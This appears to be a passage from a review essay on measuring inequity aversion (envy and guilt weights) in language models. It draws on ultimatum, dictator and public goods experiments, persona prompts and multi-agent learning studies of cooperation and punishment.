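If the risk of refusal drives the offers, a model should give less in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, than in the ultimatum game. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models in both games with nearly identical instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 gave less as dictators, except for GPT-3.5 Turbo at the highest stake. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators. The risk of refusal can't explain why those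 five shared.

If a model sets its offers to avoid refusal, it should at least make offers that the other side will accept. Araujo and Uhlig estimated how much of the available money each proposer would have earned, defining the available money as the whole sum minus the responder's acceptance threshold. They set that threshold at 25 percent for a human responder and, for an AI responder, used the model's own average threshold in the same situation.

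Every model fell short of the maximum. GPT-5 mini came closest, losing 8 percent when it played for itself against another AI. Llama 3.3 lost 96 percent in the same situation because it gave nearly everything away. Most of the models that played for themselves against both an AI and a person lost more against the person. GPT-5 mini, for instance, lost 60 percent.

Some of the largest of these losses came from offers that were too low, although Araujo and Uhlig read the losses as a sign that models aim for acceptance and not for profit. When DeepSeek advised a person against an AI, it recommended offering about 10 percent, but when it played the AI in the same situation, it demanded 13 to 27 percent. It would have refused its own offer at every stake, so it lost 100 percent of the possible payoff. Gemma also lost everything when it advised a person against a person, because it offered well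 under the 25 percent that the researchers assumed a person would want. These models weren't consistently cautious or greedy, which supports the view that each prompt produced its own answer.

### Giving a model a dark personality

Another way to test the position is to change only the character and keep the game and the stake the same. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) did this using the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of how far someone pursues their own interests at other people's expense. They wrote five character descriptions, ranging from someone who rarely harms others and puts fairness before personal gain to someone ruthless who may even enjoy other people's suffering.

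They gave these descriptions to 17 open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters and collected about 400,000 decisions. Proposers could split €40 equally or keep €32 and give the responder €8. Responders chose whether to accept the €8. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder refuses if α is above 1/3, and a proposer who is sure of acceptance chooses the equal split if β is above 0.5.

Models acting as proposers chose the equal split 91 percent of the time with the least selfish character description, 42 percent with the middle one and 17 percent with the most selfish. Among 4,166 people who had played the same game and taken a personality test, equal offers fell from 90 percent in the least selfish group to 34 percent in the most selfish.

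Responders changed much less, and not in a consistent direction. They accepted the €8 in 69 percent of cases with the least selfish description, 92 percent with the middle one and 75 percent with the most selfish. Among people, acceptance fell by 76 percentage points from the least to the most selfish group. (Ferraz and colleagues describe the human result the other way round in their introduction, but their own figures show that selfish people refused more.)

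This roughly fits the idea that β depends on norms and so changes with the persona more than α does. But proposers may also have estimated the risk of refusal differently, so we can't attribute the whole fall in equal offers to a lower β.

As responders, many of the models had tendencies that the personality description didn't override, which is evidence against the idea that models only follow a role. The choice of model explained 42 percent of the variation in responders' decisions, and the personality description on its own explained 4 percent. For proposers, the figures were 23 and 37 percent. Five models accepted the €8 every time, whatever personality they were given, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted it only 20 percent of the time.

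However, the descriptions gave responders little guidance. Someone who rarely harms others might accept a bad offer to avoid costing the proposer €32, or might refuse it out of a sense of fairness. Ferraz and colleagues therefore rewrote the descriptions for five of the models, telling the least selfish characters that greed should not go unpunished and the most selfish that €8 is better than nothing. Responders then followed the character much more closely, and the average correlation between selfishness and acceptance in these five models rose from −0.29 to 0.46.

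*Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) likewise reports that agents refused unfair offers more often after researchers gave them behavioral traits. A responder can evidently take on a role if the prompt states what that role means for the decision.

The models' explanations changed with the character they were given, even when their choices didn't. The share of explanations that mentioned fairness fell from 89 percent under the least selfish description to 9 percent under the most selfish, and the language shifted in both roles. As the descriptions became more selfish, responders wrote more about their own gain but accepted offers at much the same rate. This is a reason to be careful with the explanations that Araujo and Uhlig collected as well, because a model that writes about the risk of refusal may not have chosen its offer for that reason.

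Ferraz and colleagues also ran a small check on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, with 200 decisions per model in each role. Both models always chose the equal split when given the two least selfish descriptions and never when given the other three, even though the middle one describes someone who balances their own interests with those of others. GPT-5.1 accepted the €8 every time, which is consistent with an α below 1/3 under all five descriptions. A single β can explain its offers only if its expectations of refusal also changed between descriptions.

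### Can the variation be lawful?

A defender of fairness preferences can reply that people's choices also depend on the role. In Nunnari and Pozzi's pooled estimates, the human α is 0.83 in strategic games and 0.24 in individual choices. People also respond to instructions and stakes. Polachek and colleagues borrowed their instructions from a 2011 experiment in India, in which Andersen and colleagues pointed out to proposers that the lowest possible offer could earn them the most. Proposers there offered 19 percent on average, about half the usual offer, and the share they offered fell as the sum rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The defender concludes that if people can have a fairness preference while their choices vary in these ways, a model can too.

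The changes in people are much smaller, though. The α values of 0.24 and 0.83 imply thresholds of 16 and 31 percent, whereas Llama 3.3's threshold ranged from 2 to 53 percent when only the stake changed. The instructions in India lowered human offers by about 20 percentage points, while Llama 3.3's offer fell by about 85 points when the money belonged to someone else.

Models also react to whether a player is a person or a machine, which people mostly ignore. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) found in *Ultimatum bargaining* that people generally treat human and algorithmic opponents alike, though they give up more when a person benefits from the algorithm's earnings. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* reports that people consider half the most appropriate gift in the dictator game, whether a person or a language model is dividing the money. Gemma, by contrast,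 offered an AI 50 percent of $10 and a person only 11 percent.

Wealth is another example. Andersen and colleagues found no significant effect of money that people had earned before the game, but when Polachek and colleagues told models that they already had 493 rupees, nine of the ten offered less. Most models also offered more when the prompt, which opened with a request to respond like a human, repeated that request just before the answer. Many already offered more than people did, so the reminder moved them further from human behavior.

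The strongest evidence for the reply is that the sum and the types of player explained between 84 and 94 percent of the variation in offers for four of the six models Araujo and Uhlig tested. But the answers barely varied within a situation, and the regression had eight coefficients to fit 16 situations, so a close fit was likely. The fit shows that these models give repeatable answers. To show that they follow a general rule, researchers would have to predict a model's choices in a situation left out of the regression.

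A single α of almost zero describes GPT-5 mini as a responder, because its threshold was about 1 percent or less in every situation, regardless of the stake or the players. The claim that no single α describes a model is therefore too strong. When GPT-5 mini played for itself, it offered a person more than an AI, as a selfish player would if people seemed more likely to refuse. When it advised someone, however, it offered both about 2 percent.

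A repeat of the experiment on newer models gives the reply some support. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini in the same kinds of situation. Their average offers were all between 30 and 47 percent, a much narrower range than in the original six models, and none showed the extreme modes. All five offered more when the responder was a person and, as people do, lowered their thresholds as the stake grew.

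All five newer models also demanded 11 to 26 percentage points more when they acted for a person. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with older models, five of the six demanded less, so the older pattern would have predicted the wrong direction for every newer model. Gu suggests that repeated rounds of training on human feedback have led models to behave as if they were human. The results fit that idea but don't test it, because the experiment doesn't compare the same model before and after such training.

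The developer may matter as much as the generation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found that Anthropic's offered 40 to 50 percent in ultimatum games, while OpenAI's newest offered less. Polachek and colleagues, using their own instructions, found the reverse order. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 offered 20 percent. The two studies used different model versions and different wording, and testing the same versions with both sets of instructions would help show which difference reversed the order.

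## Whether the games can tell the two aversions apart

Researchers have read the same generous offer as a sign of guilt, caution or role-playing. Economists call this an identification problem, because several motives lead to the same choice and repeating the experiment won't separate them. The problem affects both the envy weight α and the guilt weight β. Some of the choices would also fit a player who doesn't mind inequality at all.

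### Generous offers from a selfish player

An ultimatum proposer that cares only about its own money and expects the responder to reject any offer below 40 percent will offer 40 percent and keep the rest. But if it thinks the responder would accept 40 percent only four times out of five and would always accept an equal split, offering 40 percent earns it 0.8 × 60, or 48 percent of the sum on average, while offering half earns it 50 percent. It therefore offers half, just as a proposer with a β above 0.5 would.

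Ross and colleagues calculated β as one minus the share offered. This formula would give the first of these proposers a β of 0.6 and the second a β of 0.5, although neither feels any guilt.

Researchers can get around this by asking the proposer what it expects, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-4o, or by removing the risk of refusal. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compares four models with people in the ultimatum and dictator games. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave more than people did in the dictator game, but only Qwen offered more than people did in the ultimatum game. If fear of refusal explained the models' extra generosity, that generosity should have appeared mainly in the ultimatum game, where offers can be refused. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because people already offer close to half in the ultimatum game and give much less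 as dictators.

### Two slopes and three unknowns

A dictator's gift measures guilt more cleanly but provides almost no information about envy. Past an equal split, each dollar given costs the dictator a dollar and puts them two dollars further behind the recipient. That is a loss whether the envy parameter α is 0 or 4, so a selfish dictator and a very envious one both stop at half or earlier.

The only way to learn about α from such gifts is to look at the mistakes. If a model sometimes gives away more than half, the rate at which those gifts become rarer as they get larger might show how much it minds being behind. *What Do LLMs Want?* takes this approach with its open models. Write s for the share offered. The formula's utility is

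v(s) = 1/2 − (2β − 1)(1/2 − s) for offers up to half

v(s) = 1/2 − (1 + 2α)(s − 1/2) for offers above half

The probability of an offer s is proportional to exp(v(s)/λ), where λ is the amount of randomness. The distribution of offers therefore gives only two rates, which are how fast offers become rarer as they move below half, (2β − 1)/λ, and above half, (1 + 2α)/λ. These two rates aren't enough to determine the three unknowns α, β and λ.

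Economists normally solve this by fixing the weight on a player's own money at 1, as the Fehr–Schmidt formula does. That works when the player's money and the gap vary separately. In this game they move together, because every dollar given changes the gap by two dollars. A strong dislike of the gap with a lot of randomness then produces the same offers as a weaker dislike with less randomness. Changing the size of the sum doesn't help, since it would at most multiply both rates by the same number. Neither the main text nor the appendices add a restriction that would settle the scale, so this is a flaw in the estimates.

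To see how much it matters, multiply λ by any positive number k. The offers keep exactly the same probabilities if the weights change to

β′ = 1/2 + k(β − 1/2)

α′ = k(α + 1/2) − 1/2

Setting k to 1/(1 + 2α) makes the new envy weight zero, so every model in the paper's table also has a fit with no envy. In that fit, β falls from 3.68 to 1.49 for OLMo 2, from 2.59 to 0.87 for Llama 4 Scout, and from 1.53 to 0.70 for Mistral Small 3.1.

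If we assume only that α (envy) isn't negative, the offers still imply a β (guilt) of at least 0.70 for eight of the nine models and at most 0.46 for Llama 4 Maverick. Which weight is larger depends on the scale k for every model except OLMo 2, whose guilt is larger than its envy at every permitted k.

The economists also cite their small estimates of λ as evidence that preferences, not noise, explain the offers. But λ can be doubled or halved along with the weights, so its size is no evidence either way. All nine estimates lie between 0.25 and 0.38, which is surprisingly close for models that behave so differently. The search for the best fit may have stopped near where it started.

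Varying how much a gift is worth to the recipient would fix this. Suppose the recipient gets m dollars for each dollar the dictator gives. While the dictator is still ahead, giving one more dollar changes the dictator's utility by (1 + m)β − 1, which is 2β − 1 in the ordinary game and 4β − 1 if the experimenter triples the gift. Dividing the second rate by the first cancels λ and leaves a ratio that depends only on β. The ratio is about 3.7 when β is 0.8 and 2.5 when β is 1.5. The same comparison for gifts that leave the dictator behind would give α.

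### What a refusal measures

Responders in the ultimatum game do give direct evidence about envy, but the size of the coins can distort it. Suppose that a responder accepts every positive offer, and that offers must be in whole dollars. The lowest offer it accepts is $1. With a pool of N dollars its threshold is 1/N, and the usual formula gives

α = (1/N)/(1 − 2/N) = 1/(N − 2)

| Pool | α for a responder who accepts every positive offer |
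|---|---|
| $3 | 1 |
| $4 | 0.5 |
| $5 | 0.33 |
| $6 | 0.25 |
| $8 | 0.17 |
| $10 | 0.125 |
| $100 | 0.01 |

The responder behaves the same way in every row, and its true α could be zero, but its estimated α averages 0.34 over pools of $3 to $10. That is three quarters of the 0.454 that *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* reports for Gemma-7B, which accepted nearly all positive offers from pools of this size.

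Small pools also cause errors when α is high. If a responder refuses $1 out of $3 and accepts $2, the formula gives an α of −2, although the refusal shows that α is above 1. The formula works only for thresholds below half the pool, and a $3 pool has just one positive offer in that range. Blanco and colleagues' halfway rule reduces the error but does not remove it. The simple remedy is to use a larger pool or smaller coins.

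Even a precise threshold may not measure envy alone. *Social preferences or moral concerns* analyzes players who put weight κ on the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone acted as they do, and 1 − κ on their actual payoff. Moral concern alone never makes such a player refuse a positive offer. If the player demands no more as a responder than it offers as a proposer, its threshold doesn't affect the answer to the Kantian question, because it would accept its own offer. But moral concern lowers the weight on money, so a given amount of envy produces more refusals.

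A responder who values money linearly is indifferent when (1 − κ)s = α(1 − 2s). A researcher who leaves out κ and applies the usual formula would therefore report envy as α/(1 − κ), which is twice its true value when κ is 0.5.

This may explain why a prompt invoking the Kantian rule made GPT-4o refuse nearly every split of 20 against 80 in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Refusing such a split requires an α above 0.17 if κ is zero, but only above 0.08 if κ is 0.5. The prompt could therefore have caused many of the refusals without raising α.

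The same paper uses van Leeuwen and Alger's data to estimate three types of people, and predicts that two of them would refuse some positive offers in the ultimatum game. One of these two types gives nothing as a dictator, while the other gives a substantial share. Their refusals look alike, so a researcher needs both games to tell a spiteful responder from a fair-minded one.

### Caring about the total or the worst-off

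Guilt and envy both concern the gap between two payoffs. Some economists think that people care less about gaps than about the total and about whoever has least. Charness and Rabin are the best-known proponents of this view, and Engelmann and Strobel tested it against inequity aversion. A simple version for two players is

U = x + t(x + y) + w·min(x, y)

where t is the weight on the total and w the weight on the smaller payoff.

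In an ordinary dictator game the total is fixed, so t has no effect. A dictator with a w above 1 gives half, because each dollar given raises the smaller payoff by a dollar. As a responder, the same player never refuses a positive offer, since refusing lowers both the total and the smaller payoff. A researcher using the Fehr–Schmidt formula would report a β above 0.5 and an α near zero for this player, which is the reversal that several teams have found in language models.

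For two players, the rival formula is the Fehr–Schmidt formula with a different sign on envy. Rescaling it gives

β = (t + w)/(1 + 2t + w)

α = −t/(1 + 2t + w)

A player who cares about the total payoff has a negative α, so its utility rises when the other player gets more, even if it is already behind. Ordinary ultimatum games can't detect a negative α, because every responder with an α of zero or less accepts every offer.

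*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses tasks that can tell the two aversions apart. It tests Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 15 published and new choice tasks. One is the Equality Equivalence Test, which has one list of choices for a player who is behind and another for a player who is ahead. Another, taken from Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, has 39 choices, each between two pairs of payoffs. The paper also deals with the scale problem explicitly by requiring the weights in its formula to add up to one.

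Without a persona, all three models put about equal weight on their own payoff and the other player's, and almost none on the gap between them. Their choices favored a larger total, regardless of who received it. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, equal weights on the two payoffs give a β of 0.5 and an α of −0.5. A researcher could therefore truthfully report that these models have more guilt (β) than envy (α), even though they have no measurable aversion to inequality.

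Abels and colleagues use a single weight ρ for the payoff gap, whichever player is behind, and a second weight θ for the other player's payoff. In the notation used here, α equals ρ − θ and β equals ρ + θ. Since θ can't be negative, β can't be smaller than α. Their results do suggest that these models care about the total payoff, but the formula could not have shown envy larger than guilt even if the models had it.

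### Equal shares or efficient ones

If models care about the total, they should reject an equal division when an unequal one creates more value. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave each model ten problems, 100 times each, that asked for the fairest way to divide a few goods among people who valued them differently. The problems and the human answers came from a 2007 study by Herreiner and Puppe.

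One of their own examples shows the conflict. It has two people and three goods, which the first person values at 45, 20 and 35 and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Values | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third good | First good | 35, 35 | Equal, but wastes the second good |
| First good | Second and third goods | 45, 65 | Best for the worse-off person |
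| First and third goods | Second good | 80, 40 | Largest total |

In one of the ten problems, exactly one division gave everyone the same value. It was the most common human answer, at 33 percent. GPT-4o gave it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. Across all ten problems, Llama most often chose a division with the largest total.

The models more often chose an envy-free division, in which nobody would rather have someone else's goods, than put the worst-off person first. They considered the worst-off person mainly when several divisions were envy-free, whereas the other half of the rival theory suggests that this person would come first. In two problems, all four models threw away a good to keep the division envy-free, so they didn't always maximize the total either.

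Arithmetic seems to explain part of the gap between models and people. In another problem, three people had three goods and five units of money to share. Giving each person the right good produced values of 45, 40 and 45, and giving all the money to the second person then made the values equal. More than half of the human participants gave this answer, compared with 8 percent of GPT-4o's replies and none of Claude's. The models' explanations showed that they often gave out the goods one at a time to whoever valued each most, which rarely produces equality.

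Hosseini and Khanna then gave the models a menu of four or five complete divisions to choose from. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70 percent of the time in four of them. In two of the problems, equality was the equal division's only merit and the menu included more efficient options, but both models still chose it more than 80 percent of the time. Gemini and Llama almost never chose it, and Gemini usually picked the division with the largest total.

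The efficiency explanation therefore fits Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B well, but fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet badly. When the latter two didn't produce an equal division, it was mostly because they couldn't find one. The same could happen in other experiments that ask a model to name a split instead of choosing one from a list.

However, the models were planners in most of these problems and received nothing themselves. A planner can dislike inequality without minding its own position, so the menu results can't be used to estimate α or β. The prompt also asked for the *fairest* division, and the models mostly went back to maximizing the total when Hosseini and Khanna gave them other aims. When a model was one of the recipients, some of its answers favored itself and others sacrificed its own share, whereas people answered much the same way in either role.

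### Playing a famous game

A model might also repeat an answer from its training data. Many textbooks and papers discuss the ultimatum and dictator games, and they include both the theory that a selfish proposer should offer next to nothing and the finding that people offer nearly half. A model will look selfish if it repeats the theoretical answer and averse to advantageous inequity if it repeats the finding.

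*What Do LLMs Want?* contains an example of each. Phi 4, as described earlier, gave a large share for a reason that applies to the ultimatum game, not this one. Gemma 3 made the same mistake but gave nothing, explaining that it was betting the other player would "accept something rather than nothing." If the models chose for the reasons they stated, we can't infer much about β from either choice.

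The problem also arises outside tests of fairness. In a second experiment, the economists measured patience with a job-search problem, which many models immediately identified as the McCall model, a standard exercise in economics. The economists then disguised it as a decision about selling a financial asset. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral Small 3.1 appeared 0.46 more patient in the original version than in the disguised one, and OLMo 2 appeared 0.52 less patient. Recognition may explain these differences, although the new story could also have changed what seemed sensible.

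Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some recommend unfamiliar games or new wording. Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model exactly what the experiment varies, because a model that has to guess may assume different background details in each version. New wording seems better for measuring the two aversions, because full disclosure would tell the model that the experiment is about fairness, which is likely to make it give the textbook answers again.

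### A test that would separate the explanations

The Inequity Game is a good starting point because it presents both kinds of inequality in the same way. But refusing the larger share leaves both players with nothing. When the other player's share is above zero, an agent would refuse only if its β were more than 1, so no choice of amounts would reveal a β of 0.3.

The solution is to let a refusal leave both players with the same positive amount. Suppose a model has 4 points, the other player has 10, and refusing leaves both with 4 − c. The model refuses if α is above c/6. If the positions are reversed, so that the model has 10, the other player has 4, and refusing leaves both with 10 − c, the model refuses if β is above c/6. In both cases the model gives up c points to remove a 6-point gap, so raising c until it stops refusing measures both weights on the same scale. A narrower gap would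 let the test detect larger values of α, up to 4 if the model has 8 points and the other player has 10.

Refusing while ahead also raises the other player's payoff, so a few more choices are needed to rule out concern for the total payoff or for the worst-off player. Each pair below lists the model's points first. The entries assume that the motive is strong enough to outweigh the points the model gives up by acting on it.

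| Choice | Selfish | Envy | Guilt | Larger total | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 10) or (4, 4) | Either | (4, 4) | Either | (4, 10) | Either |
| (4, 10) or (3, 3) | (4, 10) | (3, 3) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) |
| (10, 4) or (9, 9) | (10, 4) | (10, 4) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) |
| (10, 4) or (6, 6) | (10, 4) | (10, 4) | (6, 6) | (10, 4) | (6, 6) |
| (10, 5, 5) or (10, 9, 3) | Either | Either | (10, 9, 3) | (10, 9, 3) | (10, 5, 5) |

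The fourth choice separates guilt from concern for the total, because the equal option lowers the total by two points. Separating guilt from concern for the worst-off requires a third player. With only two players, a model that is ahead can't help the other without narrowing its lead, so both motives always favor the same choice.

The wording should avoid pots of money, proposers and the number 100. The stories could instead describe two clinics dividing hours on a shared scanner or two growers dividing irrigation water, with the same payoffs in every story. In a separate conversation, the researcher could ask the model which well-known experiment each prompt resembles, then compare its choices in the stories it recognizes with its choices in the others. The researcher should also vary the order of the options, since some models favor the first one.

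Each prompt should also name a principal, the party whose payoff the model is deciding about. The points belong to the model in one version and to a user it represents in another. A fixed dislike of being ahead would give the same β in both versions, while helpfulness would lower β when the points are the user's. The prompt must not add that the user wants as many points as possible, which was the weakness of the adviser prompt in *What Do LLMs Want?*.

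Researchers have already given models some of the necessary choices. *General Social Agents* (2025) used six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games to test agents whose prompts set their concern for efficiency, self-interest and inequality, and compared them with agents prompted with irrelevant interests such as taxidermy and swimming. The same control would be useful here because it shows how much having any persona at all changes the answers. Abels and colleagues have answers from three recent models to choices where the model is behind and where it is ahead. Refitting those answers with separate weights for the two cases would show whether the models' α really is negative, without a new experiment.

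## What each aversion does for cooperation

If a language model really had a high guilt weight β and a low envy weight α, it would share when ahead and tolerate being behind, so it would seem a good partner for a joint project. Whether it would be one depends mostly on the other group members and on whether anyone can punish those who don't contribute.

### Guilt and the public goods game

Economists use the public goods game to study cooperation. Each of *n* players gets the same sum and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. Every dollar in the pot pays *a* dollars to each player, including the contributor. The return *a* is below 1, so a contributor loses 1 − *a* on each dollar, but it is above 1/*n*, so the group gains. The game is a social dilemma because each player earns more by not contributing, but all earn more if everyone contributes than if no one does.

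Suppose four players have $10 each, and each dollar contributed returns $0.50 to every player. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with $20. If nobody contributes, each keeps $10. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider ends with $25 and the others with $15.

Fehr and Schmidt prove that a player never contributes, whatever the others do, if a + β is below 1, where a is the player's return on each dollar contributed. Contributing a dollar costs the player 1 − a and shortens their lead over everyone else by at most a dollar, which is worth β to them. With a return of 0.5, a player therefore contributes only if their β is above 0.5, and the human average in Nunnari and Pozzi's pooled estimates is 0.331. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40 percent of people have a β of 0.6. Under that assumption, all four members of a random group would be willing to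 contribute only 2.6 percent of the time. In the experiments they collected, 73 percent of players contributed nothing in the final round.

A player who is willing to contribute may still hold back because others don't contribute. Let k be the number of players who never contribute. Fehr and Schmidt show that if k/(n − 1) is greater than a/2, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing. But their proof assumes that α is at least as large as β, so it doesn't cover players whose β is larger than α.

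The condition is easy to derive without that assumption. Consider the player who gives the least among those who give anything. Each dollar costs this player 1 − a. It also puts them a dollar further behind each of the k free riders, at a cost of α/(n − 1) apiece, and shortens their lead over each of the other n − 1 − k contributors, which is worth β/(n − 1) apiece. If all the contributors have the same weights, contributions can survive only if

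k/(n − 1) ≤ (a + β − 1)/(α + β)

The same expression appears in Fehr and Schmidt's condition for an equilibrium with positive contributions. The expression is always below a/2 when α is at least β, but it can exceed a/2 when β is larger. A group with much guilt and little envy can therefore tolerate more free riders than Fehr and Schmidt's a/2 limit allows.

In this example, all four players have a β of 0.67 and an α of 0.18. Chen and colleagues estimated these values for GPT-4o from other games, using a formula with an extra moral term, so the example doesn't predict what GPT-4o would do here. The table shows one player's utility, depending on how many of the other three contribute nothing.

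| Free riders among the other three | Utility from contributing $10 | Utility from contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| 1 | 14.4 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 10.0 |

If all four players have these weights, they can sustain full contributions, because a defector would lose more to guilt than the extra $5 gained. They could also all contribute nothing, since that is an equilibrium too. If a selfish player replaces one of them, contributing nothing becomes the only equilibrium. The free rider is then a third of the other players each contributor faces, which is above the limit of 0.17/0.85, or 0.20, for sustaining contributions. Each remaining contributor does better by stopping, and each one who stops gives the rest a stronger reason to stop.

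Even with no envy (an α of zero), the limit on the share of free riders among the other players would rise only to about 0.25, and one free rider in a group of four is a third of the others. To tolerate that free rider, players with an α of 0.18 would need a β above 0.84. A larger group with the same return could tolerate one free rider at the original weights, because in a group of seven, one free rider is only a sixth of the others.

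### Envy as a threat

The players can now see who contributed, and each can pay c dollars to reduce another player's earnings by one dollar. A selfish player never pays, but an envious player who is behind might, to narrow the gap.

Fehr and Gächter ran such an experiment in 1996 with four players, a return of 0.4 and a punishment price of roughly 0.2. If each player started with $10 and three contributed everything, those three would each end with $12 and the free rider with $22. One contributor could then pay $2.50 to take $12.50 from the free rider, leaving both with $9.50. This raises the contributor's utility from −1.3 to 2.8 if their α is 4, but lowers it from 11.4 to 9.2 if their α is 0.18. A free rider who foresees the punishment will contribute, since everyone gets $16 when all contribute, compared with the $9.50 left after punishment.

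So one very envious player can make a selfish group cooperate, provided that this player also has enough guilt to contribute. Fehr and Schmidt's condition for a single enforcer is

c < α/((n − 1)(1 + α))

With four players and a punishment price of 0.2, a lone enforcer needs an α above 1.5. If three players with a β of 0.67 share the enforcement, each needs an α of only about 0.42. The players in the example are willing to contribute, but with an α of 0.18, all three would refuse to punish unless taking a dollar cost them less than ten cents.

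People cooperate far more when they can punish. In the final round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, about 80 percent contributed everything, while without punishment most contributed little or nothing. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that 61 percent of random groups would contain enough enforcers to sustain this cooperation. However, they assume that the most envious players also feel the most guilt, which they admit is not fully realistic. Nunnari and Pozzi found almost no correlation between the envy and guilt weights. If the weights are independent, the same calculation gives about 24 percent, so envy and guilt together explain less of the observed cooperation than Fehr and Schmidt thought.

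Punishment costs the group little as a threat but a lot when someone has to carry it out. In the example with a return of 0.4, the group earns $64 if everyone contributes, $58 if one player free rides, and $43 after the enforcer punishes that player. It would have earned $40 if nobody had contributed. A free rider who doesn't foresee the punishment, or doesn't respond to it, therefore costs the group nearly everything it gained by cooperating. Where players cannot punish, envy only harms cooperation, because a higher α lowers the number of free riders that contributors will tolerate.

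### Agents trained to feel one or the other

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues tested the two aversions separately in agents that learned by trial and error and were not language models. Groups of five moved around a grid and collected apples worth one point each. In one game, Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no points. In the other, Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and a patch never recovers once the agents strip it bare. In either game, an agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50.

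The agents rarely earned points at the same moment, so the researchers compared running scores in which older rewards fade. At every step, an agent lost reward for being behind the others, for being ahead of them, or for both. The best results came from an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. These weights are not comparable with human ones, because an agent loses reward again at each step until the gap fades. In the public goods game above, a player with a β of 0.05 would contribute only if the return were above 0.95.

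In Cleanup, in groups of five guilty agents, two came to clear large amounts of waste regularly, and the group collected far more apples than ordinary learners did. Envy brought no improvement. Fining a free rider makes staying in the orchard less attractive, but it doesn't lead the free rider to discover cleaning.

In Harvest, envy helped cooperation more than guilt did. A single envious agent among five was enough to keep the orchard alive, because it fined the agents that picked too fast. Five guilty agents did only slightly better than ordinary learners, because being ahead at a given moment was only weakly related to picking too much.

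As in Fehr and Schmidt's analysis, one agent averse to disadvantageous inequity can be enough to enforce cooperation, whereas aversion to advantageous inequity has to be common in the group. Hughes and colleagues call agents with the latter aversion "quite exploitable" because cooperation in Cleanup depended on every agent having it.

The envious agents saved the orchard but lost huge amounts of reward to fines. One reason is the size of the fine, which destroys fifty apples' worth of reward. Under the plain Fehr–Schmidt formula, an agent with an α of 5 in a group of five would give up reward to fine another that was even five apples ahead. Another reason is that these agents could not predict that overpicking would bring a fine, so they had to learn it by being fined.

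The benefits of both aversions disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties for inequality. An ordinary learner has trouble connecting an empty orchard with apples it picked hundreds of steps earlier. An immediate penalty for getting ahead, or an immediate fine, links the picking to a bad outcome right away. A language model that can reason about depletion from a description may need this help less.

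### Later experiments

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reran the Hughes agent with a different learning algorithm and got similar results in Cleanup but not in Harvest. The table shows the total reward per episode in Cleanup with five agents, and the reward of the lowest-earning agent.

| Agents in Cleanup | Group total | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 248 | 5 |
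| Inequity-averse | 964 | 96 |
| Benevolent (each values the others' average reward) | 1,530 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse, with estimates of future rewards | 1,353 | 252 |

The benevolent agents cared about how much the others got, not about the gap between their earnings. They produced the most, but they split into eaters and cleaners, and the poorest cleaner earned nothing. The inequity-averse agents produced somewhat less but divided it more evenly.

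Mohamed and colleagues tuned the envy and guilt weights for groups of three and seven agents and got an envy weight of zero both times, so any benefit came from guilt alone. Guilt helped less in the larger group, where total earnings were 345, compared with 820 in the group of three. Seven ordinary learners earned about 345 as well.

A strong guilt penalty for being ahead made the agents stop eating apples altogether. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. The agents in the last row of the table correct for this by estimating, from their own experience, what each of the others is about to earn. They shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally, even without access to the others' rewards. But when each agent saw only the area around it, misleading estimates led the group to harvest nothing. *Integrated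 Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) makes a similar change by applying a mix of altruism and fairness to expected future rewards.

In Harvest, seven inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935 points, compared with 211 for ordinary learners. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the loss to agents that fired at whoever was ahead. However, one run probably accounts for most of it. The margin of error, ±4,576 points, is almost exactly what eight runs would give if one had ended near −15,500 and the other seven near zero. Probably the agents fined each other hundreds of times in that run and just harvested very little in the others. Hughes and colleagues had found that one agent averse to disadvantageous inequity was enough to protect the orchard. Here all seven had the same weights, and any of them could set off a cycle of retaliatory fines.

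Envy also fails when the players are unequal for reasons other than free riding. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, ran Harvest with ten agents, five earning 0.5 points per apple and five earning 1.5. The low earners fell behind however they behaved. With inequity aversion, they stopped moving, and the high earners collected what was left. Under a related fairness rule that rewards equal shares, the low earners instead used their beam on the high earners, whether or not they had picked too much.

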